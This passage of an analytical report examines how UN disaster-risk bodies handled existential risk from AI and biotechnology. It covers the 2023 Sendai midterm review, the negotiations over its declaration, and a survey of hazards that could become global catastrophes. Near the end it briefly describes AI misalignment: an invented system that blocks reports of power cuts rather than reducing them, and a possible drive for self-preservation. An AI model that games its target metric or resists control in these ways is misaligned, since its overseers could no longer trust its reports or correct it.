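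This choice is striking because loss of control is the main reason many researchers on existential risk worry about AI. Sundaram and Mani name "uncontrollable" or "unaligned" AI among the dangers people commonly count as existential, and it was the largest item in Ord's estimate. Other speakers at the May 2023 workshop came closer to discussing loss of control than Stauffer did. Xianhong Hu of UNESCO listed human oversight among the ethical issues that generative AI raises. Li Pan, who led a working group on AI for a world federation of engineering organisations, said provably safe AI was desirable and possible.

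There were sensible reasons to leave out AI that escapes human control. The Simon Institute had found that talk of existential risk often put officials off, and this would have been the hardest part to explain to an audience used to floods, whereas misinformation was already familiar to them. In early 2023 the idea also had fewer prominent supporters in government than it soon would.

The omission matters in practice, however, because the remedies are different. If AI is dangerous mainly because it damages trust, a government can fund reliable public information and agree with its rivals on ways to check alarming reports. Neither measure would do much about a system that resists correction. To address that danger, someone has to test systems before release, limit what they can do without human approval, and be able to stop their development. Loss of control could fit UNDRR's three routes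 as an accident or an unintended effect, but readers of the summary who hadn't already heard of it would be unlikely to think of it.

The three routes also don't fit well with harm that someone causes openly and perhaps legally. The *UN Global Risk Report*, which uses data from 2024, lists the concentration of power through technology separately from AI and biological risks. A government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would be using the technology just as it intended. Whether to call that misuse is a political question, and UN member states would be unlikely to agree on it.

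### Whether governance can keep pace

In its summary, UNDRR says only that it is becoming "more difficult" for risk governance to keep up. Stauffer went further, calling reactive governance the core vulnerability. In the disaster field's terms, this places the weakness in society as well as in the technology. In a 2018 paper that Sundaram and Mani describe as influential, Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues similarly argued that an existential risk can come from an extreme vulnerability as well as an extreme hazard.

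According to IRDR's record, Stauffer said that regulation develops more slowly than data on risks, and much more slowly than the technology itself. In a hypothetical case, a company releases a new version of an AI system every year. Researchers need two years to document a harm, and a parliament needs three more to pass a law. By the time the law takes effect, the version that prompted it is five generations old.

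Societies often tolerate such delays. Governments made cars and medicines safer largely by learning from deaths, and enough people survived to benefit. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, so waiting for proof of harm would not work for this kind of risk, however quickly governments then acted. This is the best part of the argument, and it would hold even if technological change slowed down.

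The weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention is enforcement, which faster lawmaking would not fix. The convention entered into force in 1975, before most modern genetic engineering existed, but it still covers new methods because it bans the weapons themselves, however they are made. Sundaram and Mani quote a 2020 survey by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, who found that international law covers several catastrophic hazards "but usually inadequately", often without clear means of making states comply.

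For AI, the claim about pace has held up well. The workshop's organisers described the launch of ChatGPT as recent, and far more capable systems have been released since. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, notes that industry leaders called for a six-month pause in March 2023, which did not happen. It found that regulation of catastrophic AI risk was still "slow to develop" two years later. The paper may stress the shortfall because it argues for a duty to regulate, but Sundaram and Mani also concluded in 2025 that governance of global catastrophic risks remained fragmented and often insufficient.

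Interests and habits may cause part of the delay. The UN Development Programme's *Development at Risk* (2025) has a chapter on barriers to change that covers "mental models and political economy" and the possibility of paralysis. A government that profits from a technology may deliberately regulate it slowly.

### What risk-informed development would ask of a government

The study's subtitle refers to risk-informed development, an established idea in disaster work. It means that a government considers possible disasters when it decides what to build, fund or permit, to avoid creating risks it must deal with later. GIDRM, a German-funded initiative on disaster risk management, argues that risks now spread across social, economic and environmental systems in ways that make them "impossible to address retrospectively". It recommends planning for all hazards together, because hazards with different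 causes often strain societies in similar ways.

A ministry checks a flood map before it approves a hospital, and moves the site uphill if necessary. Using the same method, a ministry considering a grant for a new biotechnology research centre would first ask what could escape, who could misuse the equipment and who would pay for containment, then write the safeguards into the grant. A ministry that wanted AI to handle emergency calls would find out how the system fails, keep enough trained staff to take over, and decide who has the authority to turn it off.

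According to Sundaram and Mani, the United States' Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires national disaster planning to take account of global catastrophic risks, including deliberate and accidental threats from emerging technologies. They add that the criteria for choosing the hazards on the Act's list are unclear.

Two difficulties do not arise in the flood example. Here the ministry has no map, so it must rely on expert judgement about events without precedent. Most governments also do not host the companies that build the most advanced AI. They can refuse to buy a system, but they cannot make its developer test it, and a catastrophe that began abroad would still reach them. Their main remaining option is to reduce vulnerability, with food reserves, hospitals that can cope with a surge of patients, and essential services that still work when computers fail. Sundaram and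 Mani point out that such preparations also help with smaller and more frequent disasters, so a government need not settle the argument about existential risk before it pays for them.

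## What governments said at the midterm review and the Global Platforms

Governments did little to take up the study's argument when the General Assembly met on 18 and 19 May 2023 to conclude the midterm review of the Sendai Framework. In the declaration they adopted, they agreed that people need to understand new, emerging and future disaster risks better, but left out artificial intelligence, which an early draft had mentioned twice. AI came up at the meeting mostly because two invited experts talked about it.

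### How the review worked

UNDRR began by collecting evidence. National consultations were held by 75 of the UN's 193 member states. UNDRR also received contributions from 25 UN bodies and from 26 constituencies in its Stakeholder Engagement Mechanism, a channel for groups outside government. It also drew on thematic studies, including the one on existential risk.

Two reports compiled this material. The shorter, the United Nations' *Main findings and recommendations of the midterm review* (2023), is dated 31 January and went to the General Assembly as an official document. The longer *Report of the Midterm Review* came out shortly before the May meeting. According to UNDRR's *The Reports of the Midterm Review*, both responded to resolution 77/164, in which the Assembly invited states to assess their progress, gaps and challenges.

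Meanwhile, the ambassadors of Australia and Indonesia, Mitch Fifield and Arrmanatha Nasir, led negotiations on the declaration in New York as co-facilitators. The timetable (UN General Assembly, 2023) scheduled a presentation of the main findings for 14 February, a first draft for 6 March and five rounds of informal talks between 13 March and 18 April. On 12 May the Assembly's president, Csaba Kőrösi (2023), sent the final draft to all member states. Six days later, the Assembly adopted the *Political Declaration of the High-Level Meeting on the Midterm Review* (UN General Assembly, 2023) without a vote, as resolution 77/289.

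Governments adopted the declaration without a vote, which means that none objected strongly enough to demand one. Some may still have disliked parts of the text, and Kőrösi told delegations in his letter how to put reservations on the record. The declaration is a political commitment with no legal force, but it is the only text from the review that governments negotiated and adopted together.

The dates also limit how much the study on existential risk could have influenced the result. It was online by 17 March, but by then the main findings had been out for six weeks and the first round of talks on the declaration was over. UNDRR staff may have seen drafts earlier, but most diplomats probably had not.

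### Global catastrophe in the main findings

UNDRR used the phrase "global catastrophic risk" once in the main findings, where it wrote that the complexity of such risk is overwhelming systems of government designed for gradual environmental and social change. It meant environmental danger, since the same sentence ends by mentioning the irreversible effects of breaching planetary boundaries. UNDRR did not define the term or use it again in the 54 paragraphs of recommendations that follow.

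"Existential" also occurs once, near the end, in UNDRR's reference to the "existential threat of climate change". Another passage describes reducing risk as a central part of "safeguarding human existence and security" and cites *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's 2021 report, in a footnote. Biotechnology does not come up. A recommendation about data lists AI as one of several advances that make it more important for government agencies to share what they know.

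In its footnotes, UNDRR cited particular national submissions for many of its points. It cited Norway, the United States and Viet Nam for the recommendation on sharing data, for example, but no one for the sentence on global catastrophic risk. Some governments may have raised the subject in their submissions, but nothing in the main findings indicates that they did, and the wording on human existence came from the Secretary-General's office.

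Technology received a little more attention as a source of danger. UNDRR reported that knowledge of natural hazards had improved since 2015, but less so for human-made ones. It praised new laws on emerging risks, with cybersecurity as an example drawn from the United States' submission. Cybersecurity was the closest the main findings came to the subject of the study, though it is a much more familiar problem.

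The figures on deaths show how badly a worldwide disaster fits the framework's statistics. UNDRR reported that disaster deaths fell from 1.77 per 100,000 people in 2005–2014 to 0.84 in 2012–2021, and that they averaged 42,833 a year from 2015 to 2021. But 37 countries also reported a total of 836,757 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. Those deaths alone would average almost 120,000 a year over the seven years, so UNDRR's average must exclude them.

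UNDRR acknowledged that the pandemic had offset the improvement and that the reported toll was probably far too low. The World Health Organization's estimates for the same two years add up to 5.4 million deaths, more than six times the reported toll. The headline trend left out the pandemic, so it showed disasters becoming less deadly while the pandemic killed millions of people. Leaving it out makes sense for judging whether countries are getting better at surviving floods.

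### How AI entered the declaration and dropped out

The first draft, or zero draft, of the UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023), circulated on 6 March, went further than the main findings. The co-facilitators proposed that all countries pay more attention to new, emerging and future risks, such as the long-term impact of climate change and "the adverse impacts of rapid technological change and artificial intelligence". A separate passage listed AI among the technologies governments should invest in to assess risks and think ahead. The draft contained nothing about existential or catastrophic risk, or about biotechnology.

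It isn't clear who suggested the sentence on the dangers of AI. The co-facilitators noted the source of nearly every paragraph, usually an earlier resolution or the main findings, but they marked this one "new language". They had planned to consult small groups of delegations in February, so a government may have asked for it. AI was also in the news after ChatGPT's release a few months earlier. The phrase "rapid technological change" also appears in the title of UNDRR's study, but it was already common at the UN, so the match is weak evidence of a connection.

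The co-facilitators drew on the main findings' passage about safeguarding human existence only for its point that conventional ways of managing risk no longer work.

At the first round of talks on 13 March, the G77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, and China said jointly that the declaration should concentrate on carrying out the Sendai Framework and "refrain from bringing new issues". They warned against "rewriting and reinterpreting" the framework, and complained that the draft gave states long lists of tasks without the money and support developing countries would need to complete them.

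Both mentions of AI were cut before the declaration was adopted. The G77's statement may be the reason, since AI was a new subject that the Sendai Framework does not name, but the statement did not mention AI and nothing shows that the group asked for the deletion. A government that disliked talk of AI's dangers would have had no reason to remove the passage on its uses. The removal of both fits better with a general reluctance to open a new topic, or with a disagreement about AI that negotiators found easier to avoid than to settle.

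Some other new material in the draft reached the final declaration. The draft's welcome for a G20 working group on disaster risk was also marked as new, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the declaration notes the group's establishment. Negotiators kept the general phrase about new, emerging and future risks but dropped AI as an example of them.

The G77's warning about reinterpretation posed a problem for UNDRR's study. UNDRR had argued that existential risk already fell within the framework's scope. This ought to reassure anyone who feared that the framework would be reopened, but a diplomat who opposed any reinterpretation could see the argument itself as a reinterpretation.

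In the lost sentence, governments would only have agreed that AI needed more attention. Its main value would have been in giving later drafters a sentence on AI from 2023 to copy. As the co-facilitators' notes show, UN negotiators build new texts largely out of old ones, and wording that governments have already accepted is much easier to reuse. The sentence might also have helped UNDRR persuade donors, who provide nearly all its money, that governments wanted work on the subject.

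Some of the commitments governments adopted would be useful in a global catastrophe. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the declaration calls on states to monitor systemic risk and how one hazard sets off another, to cooperate on risks that cross borders, and to strengthen prevention and preparedness for health emergencies. Better hospitals and disease surveillance would also help against an engineered virus. But none of these commitments would lead a government to test an AI system or restrict its use.

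### The panel on strategic foresight

On 19 May, the day after the adoption, the meeting held four panels on governance, finance, strategic foresight and local action. Foresight, which UNDRR had recommended in the main findings, means working out several plausible futures and using them to make better decisions now. It suits dangers without precedent, such as an engineered pandemic, because officials can still imagine one in detail and ask which supplies would run out first.

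Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, chaired the foresight panel. Two of its four speakers discussed AI, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. One was Duncan Cass-Beggs, who led foresight work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and discussed AI's promise and risks. He said AI developers cannot make decisions about risk on behalf of humanity, and he wanted people who work on disasters to speak up and demand accountability. Disaster specialists have no authority over AI companies, but they could ask developers the same questions they ask a dam's owner, such as what would happen if the system failed and who has checked.

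The other was Maxime Stauffer of the Simon Institute, who had given a talk with the same title as the study at an online workshop two weeks earlier. In New York he said that technological development can create risk, and gave examples from the environment, biotechnology and AI. He warned that by changing the environment, biology and language, "we threaten our own existence". His remarks summarized the study's argument about AI and biotechnology and added environmental change.

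Stauffer made four suggestions:

- focus on technological risk
- improve coordination and prevention
- involve the private sector
- design inclusive policies, because technology can widen inequality and inequality makes risks worse

The first matches the one proposal identified in the workshop's record. All four are broad enough for almost any government to accept. A government acting on them would still have had to decide which technologies to restrict and what to require of the companies.

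Three states joined the discussion, and the Bulletin records only India speaking about AI. China described its national work on assessing disaster risk, stressed the need for good data, and said that turning foresight into action takes political will. Mexico talked about forecasting and explaining risks to the public. India said governments need to balance the benefits of AI against its drawbacks. It compared the debate with the one over cryptocurrency and thought people-centred policies could ease some of the concerns.

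India also asked whether too much attention to risk might unintentionally prevent development. Stauffer replied that people should not see risks and opportunities as a trade-off, which did not really answer the question, because sometimes there is one. If a health ministry spends a year testing an AI system that reads chest X-rays, it may avoid a dangerous error, but patients in districts without a radiologist go without the system for that year. UNDRR itself had compared the risks of new technologies with their benefits in the study. Cass-Beggs gave a more useful answer, that governments should look at benefits and risks together. He also recommended more work on assessing global risk, which he said "should not fall between the cracks".

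India's delegate spoke for a government, unlike Cass-Beggs and Stauffer, but remarks in a panel discussion do not bind a country, and the delegate asked for no particular action on AI. The exchange shows that at least one large developing country had thought about the subject and was wary of letting fear of AI hold back its growth.

### Speeches by ministers and UNDRR

The formal speeches on 18 May are a better guide to governments' priorities, because ministers and senior officials had only about three minutes each and had to choose what to mention. Kiribati, India, Seychelles and the Central African Republic opened the afternoon session, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *72nd plenary meeting* (2023). None of them mentioned AI or biotechnology. India's speaker, the principal secretary to the prime minister, listed the hazards its new programmes would address: landslides,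 floods from glacial lakes, earthquakes, forest fires, heatwaves and lightning. India raised AI only in the panel the next day.

A minister whose country has urgent needs has little reason to spend three minutes on a catastrophe that may never happen. Malawi, which spoke next, had recently suffered Cyclone Freddy and a cholera outbreak with more than 50,000 cases and 1,700 deaths, and 3.8 million of its people faced acute food insecurity. The Central African Republic said it needed US$50 million to put the Sendai Framework into practice at all.

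Seychelles came closest to the concerns of existential risk researchers. Its minister spoke of threats to "our existence", meaning that of a small island nation, and his examples included illegal fishing, drug smuggling and climate change. But he also described a vulnerability that matters in any global catastrophe. Seychelles has one international airport and one seaport, which can take only two cargo ships at a time. He said that any disruption to the flow of goods and people would bring the country to its knees, and that events elsewhere could cause such a disruption.

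He also repeated a complaint, made the day before by a minister from Barbados, that volcanic ash did not count as a disaster because it was missing from "the accepted library of qualifying disasters". He concluded that those who allocate financial assistance should be flexible. The same problem would affect an AI failure or an engineered organism, and whether a poor country gets help could depend on whether the hazard is listed. This complaint from governments is a more practical argument for taking new hazards seriously than any estimate of the odds of extinction.

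UNDRR had published the study, but its officials did little at the meeting to promote the argument that technology was making the worst case more likely. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists 18 topics for the Risk Reduction Hub, a three-day set of events that UNDRR coordinated alongside the formal meeting. They included cities, gender, education, migration and private investment, but none was about AI, biotechnology or existential risk. The Bulletin also reports that Mami Mizutori, then head of UNDRR, talked in her closing speech about public budgets, private investment and spreading responsibility for risk across government.

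Kőrösi went further than Mizutori in calling on states to set up permanent bodies for assessing and managing risk at the highest national level by 2030. Such a body could look at dangers that no single ministry is responsible for, as is often the case with AI and engineered pandemics. But he was speaking as president of the Assembly, and the Bulletin's long summary of the declaration includes no such commitment.

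The meeting was also an unlikely place for decisions on technology because of who attended. The Bulletin reported that most of the ministers came from the disaster or development fields and that business and finance ministries were largely absent. Few of the ministers there could have regulated an AI company at home, even if they had been persuaded.

### The Global Platforms in Bali and Geneva

UNDRR's Global Platforms, the world conferences held before and after the midterm review, produced a weaker kind of text. Two co-chairs, one from the host country and the other the head of UNDRR, write a summary of each conference. Governments do not negotiate the summary line by line, so a government can attend and still disagree with any part of it. When UNDRR (2025) sent the Geneva summary to governments, it said the document "reflects the deliberations" of the participants, who include companies,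 charities and researchers as well as officials.

The Bali conference of May 2022 shows where the discussion stood ten months before the study appeared. More than 4,000 people from 185 countries took part, according to the co-chairs' summary, UNDRR's *Bali Agenda for Resilience* (2022). The conference had three main themes: governance, recovery from COVID-19 and finance. Its sense of emergency came from the pandemic and climate change. UNDRR's *Summary report GP2022* (2022) lists among the conference's main messages that every investment should take resilience into account, that the real cost of disasters is the cost of inaction, and that greenhouse gas emissions far exceed efforts to reduce them.

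By the Geneva conference in June 2025, AI was far more capable and more widely used. The co-chairs mentioned it twice in UNDRR's *Geneva call for disaster risk reduction* (2025), both times as helpful. They credited AI and open data with major advances in all parts of disaster work, and they recommended the "ethical use" of AI and other emerging technologies to speed up progress. Only the word "ethical" hints that AI might do harm. The co-chairs also noted that this was the first Global Platform to feature a humanoid robot.

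The texts differ in both status and content:

| Text | Status | Wording on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bali Agenda, May 2022 | Co-chairs' summary | Main messages on resilient investment, the cost of inaction and greenhouse gas emissions |
| Main findings, January 2023 | UN report to the General Assembly | One mention of global catastrophic risk; climate change as an existential threat; AI as an aid to using data; nothing on biotechnology |
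| Zero draft of the declaration, March 2023 | Co-facilitators' proposal | AI as a danger and as a tool; nothing on existential or catastrophic risk, or biotechnology |
| UNDRR study, March 2023 | UNDRR publication | AI and biotechnology as drivers of existential risk |
| Political Declaration, May 2023 | Adopted by the General Assembly without a vote | New, emerging and future disaster risks; both mentions of AI gone |
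| Geneva Call, June 2025 | Co-chairs' summary | AI only as a tool; nothing on existential risk or biotechnology |

The Geneva co-chairs asked governments to use foresight to deal with emerging risks. Their examples were extreme heat, rising seas, sand and dust storms, floods from glacial lakes and disease outbreaks. Recent events probably influenced the list. In the week before the conference, a glacier in the Swiss Alps collapsed and the landslide buried the village of Blatten, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2025). The list ends with "among others", so an official could add AI, but would have to make the case for it without support from the text.

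The Geneva Call does contrast "catastrophic" disasters with small and frequent ones, but the word refers there to events such as a major earthquake, which are far below the threshold that researchers use for a global catastrophe. The Call then states that earthquakes, floods, storms, droughts and heatwaves caused more than 95 per cent of direct disaster losses over the past two decades. This helps to explain its priorities, because ranking hazards by past losses puts these first and leaves out any hazard that has yet to cause a disaster.

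The co-chairs were willing to include more kinds of risk where the harm was already visible. They wrote that analysts must take account of conflict and "societal hazards", although UNDRR's own definition of a hazard excludes armed conflict. Officials at these meetings from several countries that were at war, or had recently been, could describe how fighting had made floods and droughts worse, but no delegation could yet give a similar account of a disaster caused by AI.

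## The survey that asked experts which hazards could become global catastrophes

On 14 September 2023, four months after governments concluded the midterm review, UNDRR published a second work on existential risk, the briefing note *Hazards with Escalation Potential*. Stauffer and colleagues had asked specialists from the disaster field which of the 302 hazards on UNDRR's reference list could grow into a global catastrophe. Their survey is better evidence of what disaster specialists thought than the March study on AI and biotechnology, which probably came largely from one outside institute. But it is evidence only of opinion, and the briefing note omits several details needed to judge how strong that evidence is.

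### How the authors gathered their evidence

Two of the seven authors worked for the Simon Institute, two for CSER, and one each for UNDRR, the International Science Council and University College London. The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey.

The literature review covered publications that explicitly mention global catastrophic or existential risk. Sundaram and Mani prepared it to inform the briefing note, but their published version is dated May 2025, 20 months after the note came out. Stauffer and colleagues also held two online consultations with experts. At the first, on 9 September 2022, participants challenged the approach and helped refine the survey. At the second, on 17 March 2023, they commented on the results. The authors thanked 21 people for feedback, including Alan Robock, a climatologist known for his work on nuclear winter.

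The survey went to specialists in all eight types of hazard on the list, through expert groups linked to UNDRR. The authors used 254 of the responses. They did not report how many people they had invited, or how many responses they discarded and why, so nobody can calculate the response rate. It may have been low. When the working group that drew up the hazard list consulted more than 500 people on a draft in 2019, it got 61 substantive replies, about 12 per cent.

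Of the 254 respondents, 31 per cent worked in research and academia and 17 per cent in government. Only about 1 per cent came from the Middle East and North Africa.

### What was on the list

The list comes from UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020), written by the group that Virginia Murray chaired. UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2021) then added a description of each hazard. To be listed, a hazard had to be able to affect a whole community, have a measurable extent in space and time, and be something people could prevent or respond to. Measles qualified, but the group excluded thunderstorm asthma, which occasionally kills people, because it mostly affects individuals and has no specific preventive measures. The group went through more than 100 versions of the list. In September 2019 the draft grew from 289 terms to 590 before they cut it back.

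These rules limited what the survey could find. The group left out cascading hazards, in which one event sets off another, although most global catastrophes would probably involve a cascade. It also left out "underlying disaster risk drivers", such as poverty and climate change. The requirement for available countermeasures fits poorly with the worst dangers, because nobody yet knows how to stop some of them. The group did allow for measures that people might develop in future.

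The entries vary greatly in detail. Volcanic eruptions are split into 12 entries, including lava flow, ash, lightning and landslides, while all wars between states share one. A respondent who thought a huge eruption could starve billions of people had to record this under the entry for volcanic gases.

| Type of hazard | Entries on the list | Hazards in the final ten |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 88 | 3 |
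| Meteorological and hydrological | 60 | 0 |
| Technological | 53 | 4 |
| Geological | 35 | 1 |
| Chemical | 25 | 0 |
| Environmental | 24 | 0 |
| Extraterrestrial | 9 | 0 |
| Societal | 8 | 2 |

None of the 60 meteorological and hydrological hazards reached the final ten, and neither did earthquakes. The 60 include floods, storms, droughts and heatwaves, which take up most of UNDRR's time. The disaster field was therefore not set up to deal with most of the hazards that respondents thought could become global catastrophes.

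### The rule for picking ten

For each hazard, Stauffer and colleagues calculated the share of people answering who said it could escalate. All 26 people who answered on international armed conflict said yes, so it scored 100 per cent. On flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, a score of 49 per cent. The researchers dropped every hazard with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest scores.

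Confusingly, they also called these the "10 most reported hazards", which suggests a ranking by number of votes. Flash floods got 38 votes for escalation and armed conflict got 26, so that ranking would have put flash floods higher. Their explanation makes it fairly clear that they used the share instead.

The share doesn't reflect how many people answered. Five yeses out of five scores 100 per cent, the same as 26 out of 26, but is much weaker evidence.

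The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a percentage, shows how much weaker. Treat the people who answered as a random sample of n specialists, and let p be the share of all specialists who would say yes. The 95 per cent interval contains every value of p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. If everyone in the sample says yes, the observed share is 1, and the condition is:

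1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 3.84p/n, which rearranges to p ≥ n/(n + 3.84).

Armed conflict had 26 unanimous answers, which gives a lower bound of 26/29.84, or about 87 per cent, so it deserves its place. With five unanimous answers, the lower bound is 5/8.84, or about 57 per cent, so a hazard could get a perfect score even if specialists as a whole were close to evenly divided. Respondents did disagree about flash floods, for which the interval runs from about 38 to 60 per cent.

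The rule also favours hazards with few responses. Suppose 80 per cent of specialists think a hazard can escalate. The chance of a unanimous yes is 33 per cent if five of them answer (0.8 to the fifth power), but only 0.3 per cent if 26 answer. With up to 302 hazards and ten places, some hazards with few responses could easily get in by luck. Ranking by the lower bound would have reduced this problem. For instance, a hazard with 28 yeses out of 30 scores 93 per cent and ranks below one with five out of five, but its lower bound is 79 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the other.

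This may not have affected the result much, but nobody outside the project can check. The authors gave the number of responses for only one of the ten hazards, armed conflict. They didn't give the score of the tenth or eleventh hazard, or explain why they stopped at ten. The respondents were also not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger than these margins.

A more basic problem is that it is unclear what respondents meant by "yes". The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that could kill at least 10 per cent of humanity, about 800 million people. Flash floods are brief and local, and it is hard to imagine one leading to anything like that, yet half of those who answered said one could escalate. They may have thought of floods as one link in a long chain of disasters, or counted any disaster that spreads. The paper does not include the wording of the question.

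A yes-or-no question also doesn't record how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks a hazard has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a global catastrophe this century gives the same answer as someone who thinks the chance is 1 in a million. The survey could show which hazards specialists thought could escalate, but not which ones they thought were likely to.

### The ten hazards

The authors listed the ten in no order of importance and made a short case for each.

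| Hazard | How it could escalate, according to Stauffer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | A very large eruption dims the sun for up to a decade or more and reduces the food supply of 1 billion to 2.9 billion people |
| Deadly pandemics | A natural or engineered pathogen causes mass illness and death and disrupts society |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Drugs stop working, so an outbreak is more likely to become an epidemic or pandemic |
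| Harmful algal blooms | Toxins and lack of oxygen kill fish and damage the food supply |
| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, and up to 5 billion people starve |
| Radiation agents | Accidents or explosions contaminate thousands of square kilometres |
| Infrastructure disruption | Failures of communications and power networks spread between regions |
| Hazards related to the Internet of things | Attacks on connected devices stop hospitals, banks, transport or energy supplies |
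| International armed conflict | A war draws in more countries and could become nuclear |
| Environmental degradation from conflict | Pollution and damaged land lead to further instability |

Some of the ten hazards overlap: four concern war or nuclear material, and two more concern the failure of connected systems. The emphasis on nuclear war is not new at the UN. *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists by the researcher Florian Jehn, describes a 2020 search of the UN's digital library by Boyd and Wilson, who found that nuclear war accounted for 69 per cent of explicit mentions of existential risk.

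Nuclear winter has by far the best-supported case. Five billion deaths would be more than 60 per cent of humanity, well above any threshold researchers have proposed. The volcanic figure counts people who would lose food, not deaths, but it is large enough to take seriously. The paper also notes that no global fund exists specifically to prepare for eruptions of this size.

The case for several of the other hazards is much weaker. Antimicrobial resistance was associated with an estimated 4.95 million deaths in 2019, but at that rate it would take about 160 years to reach 800 million. The authors argued that resistance would make some other outbreak worse. They concluded that algal blooms could become "a major environmental crisis" and that the Internet of things could lead to "significant cybersecurity crises", but neither phrase meets their definition of a global catastrophe.

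Their answer was that combinations of hazards and vulnerabilities, not single hazards, would lead to global catastrophe, and they drew a diagram of how the ten hazards affect each other. For example, a cyberattack might cause a blackout during a pandemic. If combinations are what matter, the list is reasonable, but almost any hazard could then qualify by making something else worse, including the flash floods that the rule excluded.

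Some of the names also differ from those on the original list. The 2020 list has no entry for "deadly pandemics", but it has pandemic influenza, COVID-19, biological agents and dozens of other diseases. It has "nuclear agents" but no nuclear winter. The authors must have renamed or merged some entries, but they did not explain how. If they pooled the answers on several diseases, pandemics would have reached the minimum of five responses more easily than a hazard with only one entry.

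### Algal blooms but no asteroids

Harmful algal blooms are the strangest entry. They occur when toxic or otherwise damaging algae multiply in fresh water or the sea. Stauffer and colleagues reported that blooms are becoming more frequent, severe and widespread, partly because of climate change and nutrient runoff. Blooms kill fish, and people who eat contaminated seafood can suffer stomach and nerve damage. This is a serious problem for fishing communities, but Stauffer and colleagues did not explain how blooms could kill hundreds of millions of people. The works they cited on blooms cover causes and management, not global catastrophe.

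No asteroid hazard appears among the ten, although asteroids are among the few hazards known to be capable of causing mass extinction. The 2020 report that contains the hazard list makes this point and notes that such impacts are extremely rare. The briefing note also gives an asteroid impact as an example of an event that could directly wipe out humanity.

Other lists usually include them. *What could go wrong?* reports that the researcher Sepasspour reviewed 31 books and seven reports and identified the eight global catastrophic risks they mentioned most often: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. Algal blooms were not among the eight. RAND (2024), in an assessment the US Congress required, also covered asteroid and comet impacts, along with supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics and rapid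 climate change.

The omission has at least three possible explanations. Few people in UNDRR's networks study asteroids, so the relevant entries may have received fewer than five responses and been dropped automatically. The answers may also have been split among the list's separate entries for airbursts, meteor impacts and near-Earth objects. Or enough people may have answered, but some said no because a large impact is so unlikely. In a later UN survey of more than 1,100 people, reported in the *Global Risk Report*, an event in space came last of 28 risks, which would fit this third explanation.

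If the first or second explanation is right, the absence of asteroids shows nothing about what experts think of them. The same weakness in the rule might explain why algal blooms made the top ten. The list puts them under aquaculture, and a handful of fisheries specialists who all said yes would have been enough. This is a guess, since the counts weren't published.

The odd result suggests that the researchers applied their rule and accepted the outcome, even though the Simon Institute was paying for the survey and had a clear interest in what it found. If they had adjusted the results to match the existing literature on existential risk, they would presumably have included asteroids and left out algal blooms.

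They then claimed more agreement with the literature than they had found. They wrote that the survey results "align with" research on global catastrophic risk and cited work on volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear weapons, AI and the environment. The results do align with that research for some of the ten hazards, but in that passage they did not mention asteroids or cite anything on algal blooms.

### Why AI and climate change are separate

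Neither AI nor climate change could have made the top ten, because neither was on the list of 302 hazards. Respondents pointed out that both were missing. The paper suggested that they were left out because each covers a whole collection of hazards, or because they are still emerging.

The group that compiled the list deliberately left out climate change because it is an underlying driver of risk. It makes many of the listed hazards worse but is not a specific hazard like a flood or a fire. Stauffer and colleagues treated it similarly, as an "amplifier" that damages food systems and infrastructure and makes pandemics and even volcanic eruptions more likely or more severe. They also noted that respondents disagreed a lot about environmental hazards, and thought this might be why people wanted climate change added, since it worsens most of them.

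AI is a different case, because the group could have included it. The list has ten kinds of cyber hazard, from malware to data breaches, but none of them refers to AI. A method that starts with a fixed list will miss whatever its compilers did not think of. *What could go wrong?* describes a broader approach by Tähtinen and colleagues, who in 2024 used 1,714 documents and 54 interviews to list 153 possible crises, including uncontrolled AI.

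The authors of the briefing note suggested that UNDRR take these gaps into account when it updated the list, which it did in 2025.

The evidence for including AI is therefore of a different kind. Armed conflict received 26 votes out of 26. The authors did not say how many respondents had raised AI, which could have been five or 100, and nobody could vote against it. The executive summary still calls AI and climate change "the most transformative processes", which is at least as strong as the language used for the ten hazards.

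### How the authors described AI

Most of the briefing note's material on AI comes from the authors' reading, not from the survey. They described AI as a general-purpose technology that could increase hazards, exposure and vulnerability in many fields, while people's ability to understand, audit and regulate it falls behind. Their examples of powerful systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Gato and Microsoft's Bing Chat, now look very limited. They also argued that AI could have worldwide effects well before it surpasses human intelligence.

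They saw AI first as a risk factor that could make other hazards worse, rather than as the direct cause of deaths. Governments and armed groups could use it for autonomous weapons, propaganda, surveillance and cyberwarfare. Officials who rely on it during a crisis might accidentally escalate a conflict, or miss the first signs of a pandemic because the system failed to flag them. People could also misuse it to design more dangerous pathogens.

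They also covered value misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow goals that its creators conveyed imperfectly. In an invented example, a company tells a system to reduce the number of power cuts that customers report, and the system learns to block the reports. They named four technical areas that need work: specifying goals properly, making systems robust in unfamiliar conditions, checking and controlling them in use, and understanding how they reach their outputs.

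They added that future systems might improve themselves or develop a drive for self-preservation. They were particularly concerned about advanced systems that control significant resources, critical infrastructure or weapons. UNDRR's summary of the March study, by contrast, did not mention loss of control.

Finally, they wrote that AI poses "an existential risk in and of itself", citing only the March study. Their endnotes credit that study to "Stauffer, Maxime, and others", which settles the question of authorship that UNDRR's own listing had left open. Stauffer was also the lead author of the briefing note, so he was supporting its boldest claim about AI with a study he had led. The claim has serious defenders elsewhere, some of whom the note cites in other passages, but the two UNDRR publications are not independent judgements of it.

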